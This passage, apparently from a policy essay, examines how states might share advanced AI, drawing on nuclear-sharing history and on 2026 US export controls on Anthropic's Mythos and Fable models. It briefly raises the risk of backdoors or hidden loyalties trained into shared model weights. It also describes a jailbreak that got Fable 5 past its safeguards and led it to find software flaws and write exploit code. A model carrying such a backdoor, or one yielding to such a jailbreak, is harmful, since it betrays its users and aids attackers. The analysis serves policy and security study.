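Smaller steps might have reduced the risk to each side. For example, the United States could have dismantled three of its roughly nine bombs once inspectors had surveyed a third of the Soviet Union's uranium mines. But Stalin wanted a bomb of his own and distrusted foreign inspectors, so smaller steps might have failed too.

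### What is different about software?

An AI leader can send a rival a copy of a model and keep the original, so neither side has to disarm first. If the aim is equality, this makes an exchange much easier than it was in 1946, when the United States would have had to give up its atomic bombs.

Copying makes a dangerous capability harder to get rid of. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a government delete one copy but couldn't prove that no others existed. An agreement would probably have to control chips instead, because inspectors can count them.

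A rival's supply of chips also limits how much it gains from shared model weights. If the leader has ten times as many suitable chips, it can run about ten times as many copies of the same model. The rival may still feel far behind, even if the leader thinks it has made a huge concession.

The rival might not want the model, because the leader could have trained a hidden loyalty or backdoor into the weights, and nobody can yet reliably rule that out. Bostrom also points out that AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw. If both superpowers ran the same model, a single failure could affect both at once.

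The best AI model is also surpassed within a year, whereas a bomb from 1946 could still destroy a city. A leader that wanted to keep a rival reassured would therefore have to share repeatedly. It could do this in the small steps that Baruch's plan lacked, sharing each new model only after the rival had admitted inspectors to more of its data centres. But the leader would have the strongest reason to stop sharing once it had a model that might give it a decisive advantage. A rival that expected this might not trust the earlier exchanges either.

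## Can sharing with only some states cause conflict?

A leading state that doesn't trust its rivals can still share advanced AI with only its friends. This selective sharing avoids handing the technology directly to an enemy, but it can frighten the states left out and make the recipients dependent.

### Five routes to conflict

A state excluded from sharing can lose relative power even if its own forces stay the same. Suppose the United States gives Japan AI that makes Japanese missiles twice as effective. China would then do worse in a war against both countries, even though its own missiles work as well as before. China will probably resent this, but it has a reason to attack only if the shift in power is large, it expects the allies to exploit that shift, and fighting now looks better than accepting the result.

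Sharing can also make an ally dependent on the leader, for example if the ally's air defences run on the leader's servers. If the leader threatened to cut off access, the ally would usually give in or complain. But war could follow if the leader used the threat to push the ally into a fight it would otherwise avoid, or if the leader cut off access and a hostile neighbour attacked while the ally's defences were down.

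An ally that gets nothing may build its own AI. This wastes money and may annoy the leading state. But it leads to war only if another state uses force to stop the project, or if the ally uses its new strength to start a fight that the leading state would have prevented.

The rival may respond by sharing with its own friends. Two competing blocs can coexist for decades, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did. They are most dangerous when their smaller members have disputes worth fighting over and the larger ones feel bound to join in. In 1914 a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in most of Europe's great powers this way.

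A capability can also leak through a recipient. An ally's laboratory may be easier for spies to enter than the leader's, or the ally may sell what it received. A leak makes war more likely if it reaches a government that already wants to attack someone and lacked only this capability. With AI, that government would also need enough chips to use what it got.

### An example with three states

Suppose a leader, its ally and an outsider have capabilities of 10, 4 and 6. The leader can share with the ally alone or with both.

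| | Leader | Ally | Outsider | Outsider's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| Shares with the ally | 10 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| Shares equally with both | 10 | 8 | 10 | 36% |
| Shares with the ally, which leaks | 10 | 8 | 7.7 | 30% |

Sharing with only the ally lowers the outsider's percentage by five points, even though the outsider's capability stays at 6. In the last row, the outsider returns to 30% by obtaining only 1.7 of the 4 points that the ally gained, so a partial leak from an ally with poor security can cancel the effect on the outsider.

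The leader's share also falls, from 50% to 42%, when it shares with only the ally. This leaves the leader better off only if the ally stays on its side.

Suppose these shares are the outsider's chances of winning a war in the earlier two-year example. Fighting this year is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the outsider. Peace could be worth up to 1.05, so the leader can easily offer enough to prevent a war. But if the prize lasts 20 years and the shift is permanent, fighting now is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 = 5.8, while waiting is worth at most 1 + (0.25 × 19 − 0.2) = 5.55. The outsider now attacks over the same five-point shift because its weaker position would last 19 years instead of one.

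Real states' capabilities can't be added up like this, because a point of hacking skill isn't the same as a point of missile defence, and a nuclear-armed outsider can protect itself with a small share of the total. The count is also only right if the ally would fight. If the ally would stay neutral, the outsider's 6 points face only the leader's 10, whether or not the leader shares. An ally with its own copy of the weights keeps its 8 points if the leader stops sharing, but one that uses the leader's servers can quickly fall back to 4.

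### Britain: partner, outsider and partner again

The United States shared its atomic bomb work with Britain, stopped, and later resumed, so Britain's history shows some of the effects of both sharing and withholding. The Quebec Agreement (1943) merged the British and American bomb projects. Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it.

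Roosevelt died the following April, and officials couldn't find the American copy of the 1944 agreement. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers because its subject, "Tube Alloys" (the British code name for the bomb project), sounded related to guns.

In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee wanted this to include help with the reactors Britain was planning, but Truman replied that the words covered only basic science. American negotiators also didn't want a private deal with Britain to spoil the UN talks, where they would soon present the Baruch Plan. They hesitated, too, to help build plutonium reactors in a country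 so exposed to attack.

Congress passed the McMahon Act in August 1946, which ended nuclear sharing with Britain. The UK Defence Journal reports that Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the act, later apologised to Churchill and said it would never have happened if Congress had known about the wartime agreement.

In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build a British bomb. The American cut-off was one reason, but the British had wanted a bomb since 1941, and their decision to build large plutonium reactors came before the McMahon Act. They also worried that the United States might withdraw from Europe again, and that Britain would stop being a great power. The cut-off probably made them more determined, but it also slowed them down. They tested their first bomb in October 1952.

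Britain had leverage while the Americans were withholding information. The two countries were splitting new uranium ore equally, and Britain was piling up more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948, a new arrangement gave the United States most of the ore and allowed limited exchanges of information in nine areas. Allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment have similar leverage over a leader in AI.

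When sharing ended, Britain also lost its say over American use of the bomb. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the United States had always been actively considering using the bomb in Korea. Attlee flew to Washington, but in the published statement Truman promised only to keep him informed. An ally with a veto might have restrained the leading state, which would have reassured outsiders too. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly suggests that a group of states developing AI without China might still reassure Beijing if America's partners seemed likely to moderate American behaviour.

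Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. On 3 July 1958, Britain and the United States signed a new agreement to share nuclear weapons information. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* says this followed years of discussion and the continued development of both countries' programmes. The United States had therefore rewarded Britain for building weapons that it had refused to help Britain build.

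Britain's exclusion from American nuclear cooperation had also encouraged haste. The British government wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to win back that cooperation, and pressure to produce material for it contributed to a serious reactor fire at Windscale in October 1957. An excluded ally that hurried to build its own advanced AI might likewise take risks that a partner wouldn't need to take.

Renewed sharing made Britain more dependent on the United States. In 1959 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that Britain would be able to buy parts of atomic weapons, though not the warheads. Britain cancelled its own long-range missile the next year and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, mainly because it was expensive and kept failing tests. This caused a political crisis in London, but Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell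 Britain Polaris missiles instead. The alliance survived because neither country feared an attack by the other and they had a common enemy.

### Did wartime sharing help to cause a war?

The most harmful effect of sharing with Britain may have been a leak to the Soviet Union, because the spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission. Without espionage, the Soviets might have tested their first bomb a year or two later than 1949.

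The following spring Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. A Soviet summary of his talks with Kim Il Sung lists the Soviet bomb among the reasons Stalin thought the United States was less likely to intervene. Without the stolen designs, he might not have had a bomb when the invasion began in June 1950.

This is a plausible way for sharing to lead to war, but the evidence doesn't fully establish it. The communist victory in China and the Sino-Soviet alliance also encouraged Stalin. And keeping the British out of Los Alamos wouldn't have kept the designs secret, because American workers there, such as Theodore Hall, were also spying.

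### China and the Soviet Union

Soviet sharing with China ended much worse, and this is the only case here where the sharing state later considered attacking the recipient. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb and technical information on how to make one. Khrushchev wanted Mao's support while his own position in the communist world was weak.

In June 1959 he broke the promise. Moscow told Beijing that the transfer could harm Soviet talks with the United States and Britain about banning nuclear tests. Mao had also alarmed Soviet leaders by shelling islands held by Taiwan in 1958 and talking calmly about surviving a nuclear war. The Soviet Union withdrew its technical experts from China in 1960. China named its bomb project "596" after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a bomb in October 1964.

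China already wanted a bomb when the Soviet Union promised to help it build one. In January 1955 Mao had decided to pursue the weapon, and earlier American hints about using nuclear weapons in the Korean War gave him a strong reason. Soviet help saved China time. Before they left, Soviet engineers had helped with the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which produced the uranium for the first test. The Soviet Union's later refusal to keep its promise lost it much of the goodwill it had gained, but the Chinese kept what they had learned.

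The alliance would probably have broken down anyway. The Soviet Union and China disagreed about Stalin's legacy, relations with the United States, Taiwan and India, and who should lead the communist world. The fighting in 1969 was over their border. But that year the Soviet Union also considered bombing China's nuclear sites, which were part of a programme it had helped to build.

A state leading in AI could make the same mistake by promising a partner model weights, delivering enough technology to speed up the partner's programme, and then going back on its promise. The partner would become both stronger and angrier. For this to lead to war, as it nearly did in 1969, the two states would probably also need a serious dispute about something else.

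### The nuclear fleet that NATO never built

NATO's Multilateral Force shows how an outside state reacts when a country shares weapons with an ally that the outsider fears. The United States raised the idea in 1960, and from 1963 it promoted a version in which 25 ships with crews from several NATO countries would carry a total of 200 Polaris missiles. The United States would keep a veto over firing them. The plan was meant to give West Germany a role in nuclear defence so that it wouldn't want a bomb of its own.

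The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and strongly opposed any German access to nuclear weapons. The American veto did little to reassure the Soviets, because a later president could give it up. Soviet negotiators made clear they wouldn't accept a non-proliferation treaty that left room for the force. Several NATO members also disliked the plan, and President Johnson stopped pushing for it at the end of 1964.

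The force didn't cause a war, but it never came into effect, so we can't tell from it whether the Soviet Union would have fought to stop it. The Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962 is better evidence. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany was a central cause of that crisis, in which American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the new border. If he's right, the prospect of sharing helped bring two nuclear powers close to fighting. But the Soviet Union also had to stop East Germans from leaving through West Berlin, and other historians think this mattered more.

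NATO found a less threatening substitute in a new Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany and others a role in planning without control of the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, NATO had already agreed in 1962 that the United States would consult its allies before using nuclear weapons if time allowed, and the United States reached a separate understanding with West Germany in the late 1960s.

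The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. NATO members took this to allow consultation and the American bombs already stationed in Europe, since the bombs stayed under American control until war broke out. West Germany signed in 1969. The state leading in AI could make a similar compromise by consulting its allies and using its models to help defend them, but not giving them the model weights, since a frightened rival would see that transfer as a step towards attack.

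### When rivals compete to share

A rival doesn't have to fight when it sees the leader attracting partners. It can make them a better offer. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, use this to explain why both superpowers gave up much of their nuclear secrecy in the 1950s. They find three stages:

- **Competitive shaming.** The Soviet Union criticised American nuclear policy, which put pressure on Washington to show other countries some benefit. President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953.
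- **Outbidding.** The Soviet Union started its own sharing programme to win over or keep friendly states.
- **Cooperation between the blocs.** Both superpowers realised that sharing could undermine their control over weaker states. They worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

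The Cold War competition to share nuclear technology is the best evidence here that rival sharing blocs needn't lead to war. It also undermines part of Amodei's plan for an entente, which is modeled on Atoms for Peace. He expects the offer of benefits to isolate the coalition's adversaries, but in the 1950s the Soviet Union responded with a similar offer of its own. China could do the same with AI, and publishing model weights would make this easy. Smaller states would benefit from having two suppliers and would gain less by committing permanently to one side.

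But Colgan and Miller describe their case studies as a test of whether the theory is plausible, so the cases don't show how often competition ends in cooperation. The blocs also cooperated too late to prevent some dangerous transfers. India received help from many suppliers in the 1950s and 1960s and tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, suppliers set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. A delay of almost twenty years between sharing and effective controls would be far too long for AI.

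### Why states give others nuclear help

Countries have often helped others to get nuclear weapons on purpose. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that they do so mainly for strategic reasons, because nuclear weapons constrain strong states more than weak ones. If Iran gets a bomb, the United States can no longer invade it safely. A country that could never invade Iran loses little and may even be glad that the United States is less free to act. A state is therefore more likely to help another build a bomb if:

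- it couldn't invade the recipient anyway
- it has an enemy in common with the recipient
- it doesn't depend on a superpower for its security

Kroenig's main example is French nuclear help to Israel from 1959 to 1965. France couldn't realistically fight a war on Israeli territory, and both countries opposed Egypt, which supported the Algerian rebels fighting French rule. France was also independent enough to ignore American objections. The United States had refused to help France build a bomb, so France had little reason to protect an American policy that had excluded it.

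In a 2009 statistical study, Kroenig found no support for the common idea that states provide this kind of help for money. He also reports in *Importing the Bomb* that countries that receive such help are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

In the Soviet–Chinese case, his conditions gave reasons both for and against sharing. The two countries shared an enemy, the United States, which favored sharing. But the Soviet Union could invade China, so a Chinese bomb would limit Soviet freedom of action. Khrushchev's promise and later change of mind fit the theory fairly well, although a theory that can explain both decisions is harder to prove wrong.

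French help may also have contributed to a war. In May 1967 Egyptian aircraft flew over Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, which France had supplied, and Israeli leaders feared an attack on it. Israel attacked Egypt in June. Most historians give more weight to Egypt's troop movements and its blockade of Israeli shipping, but fear for the reactor probably added to the tension.

If the theory applies to AI, the United States should be reluctant to give even its allies capabilities that make them independent, because it gains from protecting them. Weaker countries should be more willing to spread AI that makes American intervention harder. But nuclear weapons are mainly useful for deterring an invasion, while AI can help a state attack, so even a weak supplier might have reason to fear what the recipient does with it.

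Technology shared with one state can also spread to others. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands and later helped spread nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A leading state that gives a model to a trusted partner therefore also has to trust that partner's employees.

Not every kind of sharing spreads weapons, though. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian nuclear programs draw attention from other governments, and that a country dependent on foreign supplies has more to lose from sanctions if it tries to build a bomb. A state that leads in AI might get a similar benefit from giving other states supervised access to its models, but not from sharing the model weights.

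### Sharing protection instead of weapons

Some evidence suggests that selective sharing can prevent conflict, at least when the leader shares protection. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This could partly be because protectors prefer allies that don't want a bomb, but some individual cases also suggest that protection itself discourages states from seeking one.

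In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee feared further withdrawals and began a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States threatened to end its military support, and by early 1976 Park had cancelled a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American protection had reduced South Korea's wish for a bomb, and South Korea gave in because it depended on that protection.

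Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) is more sceptical about alliances in general. Lanoszka argues that they prevent proliferation less well than people assume, and that it's easier to stop an ally from starting a nuclear weapons programme than to end one. Troops stationed in the ally's country help make a guarantee believable. Once an ally has started a programme, its economic or technological dependence on its protector does the most to stop it, so dependence that an ally resents can also prevent another arms race.

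A state that leads in AI could protect an ally without giving it much that it could use to attack. For example, the leader could use its best model to find and fix flaws in the ally's power grid without handing over the model. The ally would have less reason to build its own, and states outside the arrangement would have less to fear than if the ally had received the model's weights. However, better defences might encourage the ally to take more risks, which could endanger those states.

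Some of this protection is also easier to believe than a nuclear guarantee. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Fixing an ally's power grid doesn't put any American city at risk, though defending the ally against invasion still might. But an ally could lose the help at any time.

### An "AI cartel"

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that states share rules instead of technology. They want leading states, including the United States and China, to form an "AI cartel" with the main AI companies. The cartel would aim to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, so that a state could see when a rival was arming and wouldn't have to treat every data centre as a threat.

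The cartel might require military systems to carry a hidden digital mark, run on special hardware and produce checkable explanations for their decisions. Members would audit each other. Countries outside it would face stricter rules and would have to adopt the cartel's standards to receive military AI or security guarantees.

Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could buy only from firms that follow the rules. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments could also lower the cost of complying, as they do for the diamond industry when their customs services block trade in diamonds that fund wars.

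Unlike Amodei's entente, this form of selective cooperation includes the main rival, China, and so doesn't threaten it by strengthening a hostile alliance. It also resembles how the superpowers handled the spread of nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Vaynman, whose research ISSF summarises, argue that the superpowers colluded to share the burden of enforcement and to stop either from exploiting the other's restraint.

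But the cartel's rules would be hard to enforce. A digital mark can show that a system is military, but a state that wanted to hide a military model would leave the mark out. Special hardware might be easier to detect, but enforcement would still depend heavily on audits. Vaynman and Volpe themselves explain that states resist inspections of AI because these can reveal military and commercial secrets.

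Vaynman and Volpe also say that a cartel is possible only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage. If the first state to reach AGI could disarm its rivals, the temptation to cheat would be too great. The cartel would therefore be most useful if a lead in AI turned out to be modest, and it would probably fail in the situation that people fear most. Vaynman and Volpe assume that leading states will stay close and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. The present gap of six to eight months between public models supports the first assumption, but the American habit of keeping finished models in-house weakens the second.

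The cartel would have less to withhold than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls equipment that few countries can make. As long as Chinese firms publish strong models, a state outside the cartel can download one without accepting anyone's rules. That state would still need chips, which the cartel could control more easily than models.

The states left out might respond as outsiders to an alliance do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group barred India from sensitive nuclear trade until 2008, but India still tested more nuclear weapons in 1998. China refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades and accused the superpowers of using it to protect their monopoly. It joined in 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. China might drop its objection to exclusive AI clubs if it got a similar place in one, but India or Brazil could then make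 the same complaint.

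## How have the United States and China shared their strongest models?

Until 2026, almost anyone who could pay for the best American AI models could use them, unless they lived in China, Russia or another country that the companies refused to serve. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws to sell openly, and offered it only to chosen organisations. Two months later the US government stopped foreigners from using the next version. By July, Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models.

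### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shares its Mythos models through a programme called Project Glasswing. Members, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, use the models to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. They have supervised access and don't receive the weights. By June, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

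Anthropic, a private company, was therefore deciding which countries could use Mythos, one of the world's best hacking tools, and the American government disliked at least one of its choices. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes officials' fear of a leak through allied partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. There is no public evidence that anything reached China this way.

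Earlier in the year, Anthropic and the government had clashed over military and surveillance uses of Anthropic's models, and the administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to phase out its products. But in April the government was preparing to give major agencies a version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, a Bloomberg report in The Spokesman-Review.

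On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing members. Before the launch, the American government and Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's account. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

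Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This is a practical problem for any state that wants to share AI selectively, because if it can't tell users from friendly countries apart from everyone else, it has to cut off both.

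The two sides disagree about why the order was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It added that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost every new release.

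Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit. If that's right, the order kept allies from using Fable 5 because of a capability they could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a critic quoted in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) made a similar complaint, that the controls restricted only the organisations that desperately needed to test their own systems.

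Personal hostility may also have contributed. President Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat, though he said relations had since improved. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, so the feud with Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

### Was the order legal?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department can put temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It can also require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The order put the same restrictions on all foreigners, whether a British hospital or a Chinese spy agency. Mayer Brown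 thinks the models' hacking skills give some basis for the fear about military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

The order also depended on treating remote use of a model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software online was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators didn't think it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed to a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order and argued that they didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

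These legal questions matter to allies because their hospitals, banks and cyber defenders mostly use American AI remotely. If remote use is an export, the Commerce Department can end it with a letter. Allied governments can't easily plan for that, especially when the department has told companies for more than a decade that remote use isn't an export.

### What still applied to Mythos 5?

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them among the country's largest, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

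| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | A small number of Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved American organisations |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 1 July | Back on general sale worldwide | Approved American organisations, with other partners waiting |

News reports differ about the last two rows. A week later, Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* still described Mythos as available only to selected American organisations, and mentioned the end of export controls only for Fable. But Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, clearly states that neither model needed an export licence any more.

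Mint was right about who could use Mythos 5 but not about the law. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only for the American organisations approved four days earlier and was still "coordinating" with the government about the other Glasswing members, in the United States and abroad. From July, Anthropic could legally have given Mythos 5 to a French bank, but it didn't do so straight away and consulted the government first.

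The government kept a good deal of informal control. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 26 June reserved the right to change the licence rules and the approved list at any time. A company that had just lost two products overnight had good reason to ask the government before sharing them again, whether or not the law required it.

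Allies may therefore have waited much longer than the legal dates suggest. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, published after the midterm elections in November, says the ban was first relaxed after "a couple of months". That doesn't fit the legal record, but it might describe when Australian agencies got the model back.

Fable 5 also came back in a weaker form. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The company promised the American government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for the tests, but made no similar promise to any ally.

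Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also started work on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If governments acted only on jailbreaks above a published score, allies could at least predict when they might lose access.

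### Access to later models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limited release a short-term step and expected wider access within weeks. Axios reports that the company told the government such reviews weren't sustainable.

By September the leading American companies were selling their models in two tiers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1's successor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is also on general sale.

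OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to offer it to ordinary paying customers within days. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company said the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers gets the model's full hacking abilities. Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to Business Today.

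By the end of 2026, vetting had replaced nationality as the main factor in which models a customer could use. A Brazilian company can buy Fable 5.2 just as an American one can. But a Brazilian government agency that wants the strongest hacking model has to convince an American company, and probably the American government, that it can be trusted.

### Allies find out how dependent they are

A year before the order, the White House had encouraged other countries to build on American AI. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, read the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as telling allies to fall in line with American technological dominance. Governments that had built on American AI had more to lose in June 2026.

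Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that Canada's government had received access to Mythos only days before the ban. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also shut out people in allied countries who defend networks against hackers. A single letter ended access the same evening, whereas ending American nuclear help to Britain in 1946 took months of negotiation and an act of Congress.

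Allied governments protested but mostly tried to get back in. The best account of their reactions is Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published on 2 July:

- The European Commission wanted more talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. In the meantime it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model. It also sent a delegation to the United States to prepare a wider dialogue on AI, but insisted that European laws weren't up for negotiation.
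- The United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to be included when the United States decides how to control AI, so that they could apply similar standards and wouldn't have the rules imposed on them.
- Cohere, a Canadian AI company, expected governments to work with American technology where they could and build their own where they couldn't.

Pressure also came from within the United States. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argued after the midterms that the government should never have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She wanted Australia to have priority access to the best American AI.

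The episode is good evidence that selective sharing makes recipients dependent, but weaker evidence that it drives them to build their own AI. Cohere's co-founder, Aidan Gomez, called the order a "massive wake-up call", and the European Commission cited it as proof that Europe needed technological sovereignty. But Cohere benefits from this alarm because it sells an alternative to American models, and the Commission had been making the same argument for years. No ally appears to have produced a frontier model in response by December.

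A government that decided in June to build a frontier model would need more than six months, because it would first have to find researchers, chips and electricity, and the best chips are American designs. If allies are seriously hedging, the first signs will appear in their budgets and data centres.

Some allies may try to gain influence by hosting American AI. Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, as a second place to train its models. David Wroe, of the organisation Good Ancestors, told the Australian press that attracting such infrastructure was very much in Australia's interest. Hosting it would give Australia something Anthropic needs. But an American company would still own the models, and having a data centre doesn't guarantee a country the right to use the models that run there.

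### Joining an American bloc without getting the models

European governments also moved closer to the United States while it was keeping its best models from them. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of critical minerals, chips and other things AI depends on.

Europe had reasons to join Pax Silica even without access to Mythos. It needs American chips and cloud services as well as models, and staying out wouldn't have brought Mythos back any sooner. Europe also has something to bargain with in ASML's chip-printing machines, as Britain had in its uranium in the 1940s. If the Europeans asked for access to Mythos in return for joining, they didn't get it immediately.

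For now, the United States has more leverage. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration hesitate. An ally angry about losing access has few options other than to wait, build its own models slowly, or use Chinese ones.

### China's models are open to almost everyone

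Chinese companies have shared their technology much more widely than American ones. Most of the Chinese companies still publish the weights of their best models, as both 80,000 Hours and Ahmed reported in late 2026. People download these models worldwide, including in the United States. One attraction is their lower cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

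Users who have downloaded an open-weight model also can't suddenly lose access to it. Suppose a Kenyan hospital group uses GLM-5.2 to manage its records. If China's government banned the model's developer from serving foreigners, the hospitals could keep using their copy. They would lose only future versions, which makes them less dependent than a customer of Fable 5.

China's government also offers help to developing countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build their AI skills and infrastructure, and that September China announced a plan that included training courses for developing countries. In 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The superpowers competed in a similar way to share nuclear technology in the 1950s. It's hard to tell how much help China has actually provided. A training course is far less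 valuable than a frontier model, so the free models from Chinese companies probably matter more to most countries than the official programmes.

Chinese AI companies have a commercial reason to publish their models. They are behind, and giving models away helps them attract users who would otherwise choose American products, so publishing them doesn't necessarily mean the companies are serving Chinese foreign policy. Giving models away is also expensive. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If they caught up, or if their investors lost patience, they might start charging for their best models, as American companies do.

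American allies are also wary of Chinese AI. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 because of security concerns. The June order gave Chinese companies a good argument for their models, but it didn't make governments that fear Chinese spying want to run their defences on them. Nothing suggests that an ally changed sides. The customers most likely to combine American and Chinese AI are private firms and countries aligned with neither power.

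### What has Beijing restricted?

In July, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said China was considering its own limits on foreign access to advanced models. Officials from the Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month discussing the issue with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered unreleased models, and it wasn't settled whether any limits would apply to open-weight models as well as closed ones. The Straits Times carried the report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

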